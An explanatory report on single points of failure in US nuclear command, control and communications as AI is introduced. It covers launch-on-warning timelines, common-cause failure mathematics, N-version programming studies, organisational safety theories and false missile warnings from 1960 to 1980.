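# Single points of failure when AI is integrated into nuclear command, control and communications

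## What nuclear command and control does, and what a single point of failure is

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, equipment, links and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its nuclear forces. Designers protect these systems mainly by duplication, providing several sensors, command posts and radio links so that the rest still work if one is lost. Duplication stops helping when all the copies depend on one shared thing, such as a power supply, a piece of software or a computer centre. A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. In the past few years, people have worried that artificial intelligence will add new ones as armed forces adopt it for warning and planning. Judging that worry takes some knowledge of how the existing system works, and nearly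 all the public evidence on that comes from the United States.

### Five functions and four parts

The US Department of Defense divides the work of NC3 into five functions. Cortino and Murphy (2026) define them in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Their definitions closely match those in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* by Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about friendly forces, hostile forces and events that might matter. Planning means writing and revising plans for using nuclear weapons. Decision-making covers review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving the weapons. Force direction means carrying out a decision, which includes stopping or disabling weapons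 as well as firing them. Force management is the everyday work of assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces. Cortino and Murphy expect the distinctions between these functions to blur in a crisis, when leaders have little time and conflicting reports.

The physical parts of the system are sensors, command posts, communications and the forces themselves. The most important sensors for warning of a missile attack are infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and large ground radars, which track the missile later in its flight. The radars are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain, among other places.

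The main command post is the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of American nuclear forces, has its own at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. If an enemy destroys both, two types of aircraft can take over. The E-4B is a flying command centre for the President and the Secretary of Defense. The E-6B can stand in for STRATCOM's centre and launch land-based missiles if the control centres on the ground cannot. It also relays orders to submarines, missile crews and bombers.

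On the public record, the E-4B waits on the ground. This limits its value as a backup, because it needs warning in order to escape and so depends on the same sensors as everything else. The *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, the Pentagon's own reference book, says in its chapter *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* that an E-4B is "continuously ready to launch within minutes" from varying bases. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, does not mention a standing airborne patrol. Cortino and Murphy write that at least one of the four E-4Bs is in the air at all times, but the source they cite is the *Handbook*, which does not say this.

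Orders and reports travel by telephone line, undersea cable, radio relay from aircraft, and both military and commercial satellites. The Department of Defense expects some of these links to keep working through the effects of nuclear explosions and others to drop out for minutes or hours. It therefore keeps both an everyday network and a "thin-line" of survivable links meant to connect the President, the Secretary of Defense and senior commanders whatever happens. The forces that receive the orders are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, ballistic missile submarines, and bombers.

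The number of NC3 components is uncertain. Cortino and Murphy write of over 250. The Congressional Research Service gave a figure of 204 systems in its May 2025 *Defense Primer* and, eight months later, "what some estimate as 250." The increase more likely reflects a change in what analysts count than 46 new systems. Shanahan adds that the Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems, and that even the fullest official descriptions omit many ordinary military networks that feed into the nuclear ones. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces. A change made for an ordinary military purpose can therefore affect the nuclear side too.

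### From a launch to an order

An ICBM fired from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, the Congressional Research Service estimates in its paper on launch authority. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might take half that time.

An infrared satellite detects a missile's exhaust about one minute after launch, according to a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. A ground station in Colorado turns the satellite data into a report. The most detailed public account of this stage is a 2011 STRATCOM instruction, which the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes (2026) examines it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*. Officials blacked out parts of the instruction, and newer rules may have replaced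 it. The instruction divides warning into three tasks. Detection means picking out a launch from background such as aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the missile threatens American interests. Notification means passing the result to the command centres.

Ground radar detects the missile next, but only after the missile has climbed above the radar's horizon, so the delay depends on the launch site and flight path. Bruce Blair, a researcher on nuclear security, told the NZ Herald that radars in Alaska would detect a North Korean missile within a few minutes. A missile from deep inside Russia would probably take longer to come into range.

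Staff at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters, then compare the satellite and radar data, call the sensor sites to check them, and look for supporting intelligence. NORAD's commander judges whether an attack is under way. The Department of Defense describes this as partly a judgement about how far to trust the sensor data.

The Defense Secretary and senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then hold an emergency conference with the President to describe the attack and set out the options. The President may consult anyone but needs nobody's agreement. *All the King's Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, traces this power to a 1948 National Security Council policy. To order a strike, the President gives identifying codes, reportedly from a card he carries, and passes the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM.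 Crews then receive the coded launch order, called an Emergency Action Message. According to Andrew Brown of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, crews need about two minutes to fire an ICBM and about twelve to fire a missile from a submarine. A 1975 RAND report, among the declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that ICBMs would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision.

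These figures leave little time. If detection takes one of the 30 minutes, launching the American missiles and getting them safely away takes seven, and the President has ten to decide, about twelve remain for radar confirmation, assessment and getting everyone on the line. Ten minutes for the President is slightly more than some analysts allow, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the attacking missile comes from a submarine and takes 15 minutes, only seven remain for all of those steps and the President's decision. This calculation is rough, and one of the figures is half a century old.

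The deadline exists only because of launch on warning, which means launching forces after sensors report an attack and before the attacking weapons arrive. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), written at the request of Congress, attributes the pressure to missile silos, which cannot move. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off and wait. A president who believes that hundreds of warheads are heading for the silos has minutes to launch the missiles before they are destroyed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative stresses that nobody can countermand the order afterwards if the alarm was false.

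American policy is to keep this option without relying on it. Chambers and colleagues support keeping it because they think it deters an attack on the silos, and they argue that only a massive and apparently successful attack would put a president under strong pressure to use it. Critics reply that a president who acts hastily on a false alarm could start a nuclear war, and that a president without the option would have to wait for better information. Defenders answer that a president who has the option can still wait. The disagreement is largely about how a person would behave with perhaps ten minutes and an alarming briefing, which is hard to learn from any exercise.

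Chambers and colleagues describe a second source of pressure. A president who fears that the command system is about to collapse has a reason to order a launch while the links still work. A network made fragile by single points of failure can therefore hasten a launch before any part of it has failed.

### Always and never

Cortino and Murphy describe the basic requirement for NC3 as "always/never." Nuclear weapons must always work when the President validly orders their use, and must never launch or detonate otherwise, whether by accident or through an unauthorized act.

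The "always" half fails if the sensors miss a real attack, so that no decision comes in time, or if a valid order never reaches the crews. The "never" half fails if an unauthorised order gets through. If a president believes a false warning and orders a strike, the order is valid, and the codes and locks will let it through as designed. This meets the letter of the requirement but defeats its purpose. Safeguards against false warning therefore have to work before the President decides, in the sensors and among the people who interpret their data.

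Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. In the 2011 instruction, STRATCOM acknowledged that it could adjust the rate of mistaken reports but that the potential for them "can never be eliminated". A more sensitive setting catches more real launches but also produces more false alarms. Hayes shows that the military handles this tradeoff differently for two kinds of attack, using data from the same satellites. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, commanders accept more false reports in return for speed, because a few minutes' warning lets people take cover. For an attack on North America, they require unambiguous warning. Orders involve a similar tradeoff, because each added check that an order is genuine can also hold up a genuine order.

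STRATCOM requires the armed services to measure how well orders get through. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study of a second STRATCOM instruction, explains that the measure is the probability that crews receive a valid order and complete every step required to commit a weapon. The services test this and report on it each year. For the radio link between airborne launch control and the missile fields, 99 per cent connectivity counts as fully satisfactory and anything under 96 per cent as unacceptable. The results are secret. Planners leave the measure out of their formula for weapon reliability, which gives the probability that a weapon reaches its target assuming the order has already reached the weapon. Hayes concludes that the overall probability that an order gets through and the weapon then reaches its target is unknown.

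### The vocabulary of failure

A hypothetical single point of failure in NC3 is a lone computer centre through which every warning report has to pass. Losing it would cut the President off from those reports, no matter how many satellites were still working.

The usual remedy is *redundancy*, having more than one component that can do the same job. Under the 2011 instruction, two ground sites could process satellite data in parallel, with one in charge and the other in reserve, so a fire at one would not stop the warnings.

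Redundancy fails when one shared cause makes several supposedly separate components fail together, which engineers call *common-mode* or *common-cause failure*. If both ground sites ran the same faulty software, both could send the same wrong report at the same time. A defect that grounded the whole E-6B fleet would remove a reserve command post, a reserve means of launching missiles and a radio relay all at once. Neither example is known to have happened, but STRATCOM's 2011 instruction includes a contingency plan for losing both main processing sites together.

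*Diversity* means doing the same job in different ways, so that a single cause is less likely to make them all fail. For example, if the data lines or the computers at Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's underground complex in Colorado, stop working, sensor crews read their reports aloud over voice circuits in a fixed format. A software fault that corrupts a data message has no obvious way of corrupting these spoken reports.

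The main form of diversity in missile warning is *dual phenomenology*, the rule that two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar, should confirm a warning of attack. Glare off a cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared detector, but radar does not detect glare. The aim is to have two *channels*. A channel is one complete path from a measurement to a conclusion, such as a satellite with its own processing and communications link.

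Confirmation takes time because the radar data arrive later than the satellite data. The Department of Defense also presents the second sensor as an aid to the commander's assessment, and its handbook mentions no mechanism that would block an unconfirmed warning. A further weakness, inferred from the layout and not an official finding, is that the rule covers only the sensors. NORAD's staff bring the satellite and radar reports together to compare them, and any computer, display or telephone line used after that point serves both channels, so they are no longer independent.

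### Other nuclear states

Far less is public about other countries' systems. *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, a Nautilus Institute study, draws on open-source information about eight declared nuclear states, and Saltini and colleagues briefly compare several of them. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast network from the Cold War, with hundreds of sites on the ground, in the air and in space under a single decision-maker. China has a simpler network, with less old hardware to replace. In India, a council under the Prime Minister holds authority and an executive council supports it. In Pakistan, the Prime Minister leads the National Command Authority, and a military-run body, the Strategic Plans Division, manages nuclear matters. Both India and Pakistan have fewer command hubs and keep them close to the political capital, which Saltini and colleagues note raises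 concern about single points of failure. Accounts like these describe who holds authority but give little idea of which links, computers or suppliers the supposedly separate parts share, and even the American documents omit or redact much of that information.

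## Why backups fail together

A backup is useful only if it still works when the main component has failed. Estimates of its value usually assume that the two fail *independently*, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in the other no more likely. If two warning channels each fail on one occasion in 100, and do so independently, both fail together on one occasion in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). A third such channel lowers the figure to one in a million. Redundancy is attractive mostly because of these low figures, but they are wrong whenever the channels have something important in common.

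### How much a shared cause matters

Nuclear power engineers did much of the early work on this problem. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guidance on modelling it to an American reactor safety study of 1975. The simplest tool in the field is the *beta-factor model*. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those with a cause that disables every copy at once. The Greek letter β (beta) stands for the share of failures with a common cause. If p is the chance that one channel fails, then for two channels:

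P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the chance that a shared cause disables both channels, and the second is the chance that both fail from separate causes on the same occasion. With p = 0.01 and no shared causes, the result is 0.0001. If one failure in ten has a shared cause (β = 0.1), the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, which is roughly ten times worse.

Nearly all of that 0.0011 comes from the shared cause, which adding copies does not reduce. A third channel of the same kind lowers the chance of total failure only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. With ten channels it is still 0.001, whereas if the channels failed independently it would have nineteen zeros after the decimal point. Halving β cuts the two-channel figure to about 0.0006. After the second channel, money is therefore better spent on removing shared dependencies than on buying more copies.

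The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, when a real one might disable only two out of three. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from long operating records, but they have much less data for software. The 0.1 used here is only an illustration, and a realistic figure for missile warning would require failure records that governments mostly keep secret.

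### Combining two warnings

A warning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. Adding a second channel can reduce one of these errors but not both, and the rule for combining the reports determines which. Suppose two channels err independently, and each has a 0.001 chance of a false alarm on a given occasion and a 0.01 chance of missing an attack. If commanders act only when both channels report an attack, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.000001, because both channels must err together. But a miss by either channel now blocks a true warning, so the chance of missing an attack rises to 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199. If commanders instead act on a report from either channel, the chance of a false alarm roughly doubles to 0.002 and the chance of a miss falls to 0.0001.

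| Rule for acting | False alarm, independent | Missed attack, independent | False alarm, β = 0.1 | Missed attack, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 | 0.0011 |
| Both of two | 0.000001 | 0.0199 | 0.0001 | 0.0189 |
| Any two of three | 0.000003 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |

In terms of the always/never requirement, the "both" rule favours "never" and the "either" rule favours "always". A majority vote among three channels does better than a single channel on each, which is a good reason to pay for a third.

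The two right-hand columns show the same calculation when a tenth of each kind of error has a shared cause. The shared cause mainly increases the error that the rule was supposed to prevent. Under the "both" rule, false alarms become about a hundred times more common than they would be if errors were independent, while the increase in missed attacks caused by the rule hardly changes.

The choice of voting rule is fairly easy in a nuclear power station. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, by Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, describes plants with parallel channels, any one of which can shut the reactor down. The operator loses some electricity if the alarm was false, but a reactor that has shut down is in a safe state. The dispute over launch on warning is partly about whether waiting is the equivalent safe state in missile warning, so the choice of voting rule there depends on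 a strategic question that reliability theory cannot settle.

Practice is also less mechanical than any row of the table. The assessment rests on the judgement of NORAD's commander, so the rule can in effect move from "both" towards "either" depending on how much the commander trusts a single sensor that day.

### What a second confirmation is worth

The table gives the chance of an error when there is an attack and when there isn't. Someone looking at an alarm needs to know the chance of an attack given that alarm. This can be calculated with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, but only with an estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm. The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

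Suppose the odds that an attack is under way are 1 to 100,000 before any alarm is taken into account. Each channel detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm with probability 0.001, so an alarm is 990 times as likely during an attack as at other times. One alarm therefore raises the odds to 990 to 100,000, a probability of about 1 per cent. A lone alarm is almost certainly false, because attacks are so much rarer than the channel's false alarms. If a second, independent channel also gives an alarm, the odds rise by another factor of 990 to nearly 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent.

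Suppose instead that whenever the first channel raises a false alarm, the second repeats the error half the time, perhaps because both use the same processing software. The chance of two simultaneous false reports rises from one in a million to about one in 2,000, and the probability of an attack after both reports is only about 2 per cent. The second report doubles the odds of an attack, whereas an independent one would have multiplied them by 990. Even if the second channel repeats the error only one time in a hundred, the probability is about 47 per cent, compared with 91 per cent if the channels were independent. In each case the officer would see the same two reports and could not tell from the screen which case applied.

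The starting odds matter just as much. In a severe crisis, an adviser might reasonably put the odds of an attack at 1 to 1,000. Two reports from the half-dependent channels would then imply a 66 per cent chance of attack, although the equipment is no better than before. The estimate is higher because of the adviser's opinion of the adversary, and any error in that opinion carries over to the estimate.

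### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Identical copies of a program share the same faults. One remedy, called *N-version programming*, is to have separate teams each write their own version of the program, then run the versions side by side and take a majority vote of their outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that interest in the method has revived now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

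Multi-version programming was already in use by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed for too long. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red if they disagreed. Both examples come from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), which tested whether programs written independently also fail independently.

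Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The task was close to missile warning. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, decide whether they came from a threatening object, and if so signal the launch of an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated inputs and checked the answers against a 28th program that had already come through several million tests.

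Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Knight and Leveson's published statistics imply that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so they rejected the assumption of independence.

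Ordinary human mistakes caused these failures. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then occurred at both universities. Even a participant who had worked on real-time systems at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

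Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and some of his former students objected that the programming had been too casual. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to their own six-version study, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the rarity of identical faults proves little, because some of their own programs had failed on the same input through faults that looked unrelated and lay in different parts of the code. A voting system needs versions that don't fail at the same time, and they could find no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for this. They added that a NASA-led team with 20 programs from four universities had since reached the same conclusion as theirs. This is a fairly strong answer on the narrow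 question of independence. However, the programs in all these studies were small and written by students, so the size of the effect in a large military system is unknown.

Diversity still gave a worthwhile improvement in the experiment, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A single program failed on average on 0.0007 of the inputs, and a set of three with majority voting failed on 0.00004, which is about 17 times better. If failures had been independent, the published failure rates of the individual programs would imply about 0.000001 for a set of three. Judging from the counts of joint failures, an average pair of programs behaved as though β were only about 0.02, so a small overlap was enough to remove most of the theoretical gain.

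In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) complain that people often cite the negative result and leave out the improvement. They also warn against relying on the average, because some of the three-program sets were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, and a buyer gets one particular system, which may be better or worse than average.

### Why the same inputs defeat different programs

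It may seem odd that people who never spoke to each other should produce programs that fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, found an explanation that requires no contact between them at all. Imagine every program that competent teams might write for a given job, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them that would fail on a particular input x. Some inputs are easy, and θ is close to zero. Others are hard, and θ is large. For any one input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet gives:

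P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what we would expect if the programs failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which would be very unusual. So even programs written by completely separate teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. When one program fails, that is evidence that the input was hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

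Littlewood and his co-authors give a small example with five possible inputs. One input arrives 99 per cent of the time, and every program handles it correctly. The other four are rare, and 60 and 70 per cent of programs fail on the two hardest. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. Two randomly chosen programs both fail with probability 0.0037, whereas the probability would be 0.0000336 (0.0058 squared) if their failures were independent. The second program prevents only about a third of the failures, because most failures happen on inputs that most programs get wrong.

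Eckhardt and Lee assumed a distribution of difficulty across inputs and calculated how many versions of a program a designer would need to push the chance of failure below one in a billion. Five would be enough if the versions failed independently, but their model gave seventeen. They also found that adding versions can make a system less reliable. If more than half of all possible programs fail on some input, a vote among more versions is more likely to produce a wrong majority on that input. The same arithmetic would apply to AI models that share a blind spot.

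One way out is to make the versions differ on purpose. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or different kinds of testing. Each method now has its own pattern of difficulty, θA and θB. The variance gives way to a covariance, which measures whether the same inputs are hard under both methods:

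P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Two programming methods can have failure rates with a negative covariance across inputs, so that their programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose programs written by method A fail 2 per cent of the time on one half of the inputs and never on the other half, while for method B the halves are reversed. Each program fails 1 per cent of the time overall, so independent failures would coincide with probability 0.0001, but these programs never fail together. If the same half is hard for both methods, they fail together with probability 0.0002, twice the probability under independence.

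It is doubtful that anyone can achieve this deliberately. The correlation was positive in the data from the 27 programs. It was negative in an experiment with planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues describe that experiment as rather contrived. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. They also warn managers against pursuing difference for its own sake. If one method produces much less reliable programs than the other, a pair with one program from each method can be worse than two programs written by the better method.

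Littlewood and colleagues' argument also applies to dual phenomenology. They recommend channels that work on different principles as a defence against physical failures, but they do not accept that this makes design faults in the processing independent. A satellite and a radar respond to different signals, but the engineers who write software for the two might share a mistaken idea of what an attack looks like or overlook the same rare event. Using different physical signals does not by itself rule this out, and whether it is true of the American system is not public.

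If designers cannot assume independence, they have to measure how often the channels fail together, which soon becomes impractical. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 consecutive trials without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. By the same formula, showing the one-in-a-million false alarm rate in the earlier table with the same confidence would take about 4.6 million trials. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at the extreme levels of reliability that life-critical software demands. The rate of missed attacks is even harder to measure, because testers have no record of real nuclear missile attacks and must rely on exercises, simulations and other launches. A claim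 that two warning channels are independent at these levels of reliability is therefore largely a judgement about their design, and anyone who makes it should be able to list what the channels share.

### Whether organisations can do better

The people who operate these systems can notice things that a formula leaves out. Social scientists have argued since the 1980s about how much difference this makes.

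The sociologist Charles Perrow took the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor see at the time. In a tightly coupled one, events follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Good management can make accidents rarer in a system with both properties but cannot eliminate them, and a new safety device adds another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as an extra safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

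Nuclear command and control is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, at least during an alert. One weakness of Perrow's theory is that it gives no rate at which accidents should occur, so a long period without a catastrophe cannot refute it. The tight coupling is partly a choice, because the deadline for deciding whether to launch comes from launch on warning. A government that gave up that option would have a much more loosely coupled system with the same equipment.

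Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied Perrow's ideas to the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that the military controlled these weapons less successfully during the Cold War than people knew, but more successfully than they should have expected. He blames the problems on "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence.

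Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that the rush to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons. The first is common-mode error, where the added component introduces a way for the whole system to fail. An extra guard, for instance, is also one more insider who might help a thief. The second is social shirking, where people take less care because they know that others are watching too. The third is overcompensation, where people who feel better protected take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, ran a computer simulation of guards at a generic site, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how often these failures happen at real sites.

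All three have plausible counterparts in missile warning, though these are inferences, not documented cases. A new fusion computer could feed the same wrong picture to every command post. Satellite crews might pass on a doubtful report because they expect the radar crews to catch any mistake. Leaders who are very confident in their warning system might be more willing to rely on launch on warning, which could leave them less safe than if they had trusted the system less. Arms Control Wonk (2009), an arms control blog, applied the argument to Pakistan, questioning whether the country would be safer if it kept a kind of second arsenal outside its normal nuclear depots.

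Researchers centred on the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, reached more hopeful conclusions. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which do dangerous work at speed, and asked why they had so few serious accidents. This *high-reliability* school's answers include leaders who put safety first, constant training, overlapping duties, and letting whoever knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. Good organisations of this type also encourage people to report mistakes and try not to punish them for it. On this view, Sagan's picture of redundancy is too mechanical. A second person does more than duplicate the first, because they can ask questions, phone another site, or refuse to believe a reading that makes no sense.

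This is a fair point against the formulas, since no value of β allows for a sceptical officer, but it holds only if that officer has another source of information and enough time to consult it. Sagan mainly doubted whether military organisations learn from their errors, since they keep secrets, even internally, and people whose careers depend on a clean record have reason to play down errors. Lessons from aircraft carriers are also hard to apply to missile warning. A carrier's crew handles thousands of landings a year and finds out within seconds whether each one went well. No missile warning crew has ever handled a real nuclear attack, so crews have to learn what they can from drills and false alarms.

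## False warnings of attack, 1960 to 1995, and what stopped them

Most of the false alarms on public record are American. Those of 1979 and 1980 are the best documented because they led to a Senate inquiry, an audit and several secret memos to President Carter that the government has since released. In most cases people recognised the error by comparing the warning with information that had reached them by a separate route, which was sometimes designed into the system and sometimes available by luck.

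### The moon and a test tape

On 5 October 1960, a new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated that dozens of Soviet missiles were approaching. NORAD went to its highest alert level, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (cited in Gulf News, *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*). The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. The radar's pulses reached the moon and returned about two and a half seconds later, and the equipment processed these late echoes as if they came from objects much closer to Earth.

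The United States had no other kind of missile sensor to check the radar against, because it did not yet have infrared warning satellites in regular service. In the usual account, officers doubted the report partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the United Nations. That inference was sensible, but officers could not have made it in most other weeks. They quickly understood that the warning was false, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's overview of declassified papers on these alarms.

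The next false alarm came on 28 October 1962, the day the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba. A radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, was monitoring the island for missile launches. According to Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, its operators were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. They mistook the combination for an attack and told NORAD to expect an explosion near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 in the morning. The alarm ended within minutes, when no explosion occurred.

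The mistake could have been exposed sooner, but other radars covering the same area were not working, and the office that normally told the site about passing satellites had switched to other work because of the crisis. Waiting for an explosion is a reliable test of a warning, but a president who has to decide before the warheads arrive cannot use it.

### How often an alarm became serious

By 1979 the American system had both satellites and radars, and a fixed routine for doubtful reports. Four command posts took part: NORAD, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, an alternate centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), which reports an investigation by two senators, describes three levels of telephone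 conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers evaluate a detection. If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and starts measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference brings in the President.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
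| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers considered a possible threat to North America 147 times in 18 months, or about once every four days, but held only four threat assessment conferences. The first came after a radar detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The others followed the exercise data of November 1979, a real Soviet launch of four test missiles whose possible paths included North America, and the chip failure of June 1980.

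Computer faults were unusual. The routine conferences arose from sensor detections or changes to the sensors themselves, and duty officers got practice with these every day. NORAD staff told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment generated false information perhaps two or three times a year, and they had kept no records of it before June 1980. Yet such faults caused two of the four serious alarms. They arose after the sensor data had been combined. At that stage, having two kinds of sensor gives protection only if somebody can still see the original reports.

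On 3 October 1979, a rocket body was mistaken for a missile, and the ordinary safeguard of checking one radar against others worked with little time to spare. At four in the morning, the Pentagon put Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, on a conference call. One of three radars on the West Coast was reporting, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The duty officer considered raising the alert further, but no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. In a memo, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called the experience "very chilling". He had heard NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The radar was tracking a real object, so confidence that it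 was working properly did little to show whether the object was a missile.

### Exercise data on live screens, 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, NORAD's warning displays showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The data came from a simulated attack that NORAD was using to test software for its new computer system, the 427M. The simulation was meant to run on an off-line backup system, according to a U.S. Space Force account, but the simulated data got into the live one.

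The 427M passed warnings automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, so officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon saw the same apparent attack as officers in Colorado. The displays at all four command posts came from one computer system, so they provided only one piece of evidence, even though their agreement could look like strong confirmation.

Direct lines from some of the sensors to the command posts exposed the error, as Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained to Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed conditions that would have been impossible in a real attack. The warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were also working normally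 and showed nothing.

Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data went out for three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD formally stated its confidence that there was no attack. The six- and eight-minute figures may have different end points.

The alarm escalated to a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and so did the President's airborne command post, without the President on board. Accounts conflict on how the nuclear forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. According to Gulf News, The New York Times reported a low-level alert at missile bases. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered increased alert measures for nuclear forces.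 He had access to the military's reports, but he was also defending his department.

Sources also disagree about the date of the best-known story attached to this alarm. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council official, wrote in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) dated this to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019), another version of the Inter Press Service article, dates it to 3 June 1980.

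The later date seems more likely. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., and the faulty chip put 2s where there should have been zeros, which could produce a number like 2,200. The 250 in the first call fits less well. If the story is broadly accurate, a false warning came within a minute of reaching the President even though officers at the command posts had already begun to doubt it, because the warning was passed up the chain faster than their doubts were.

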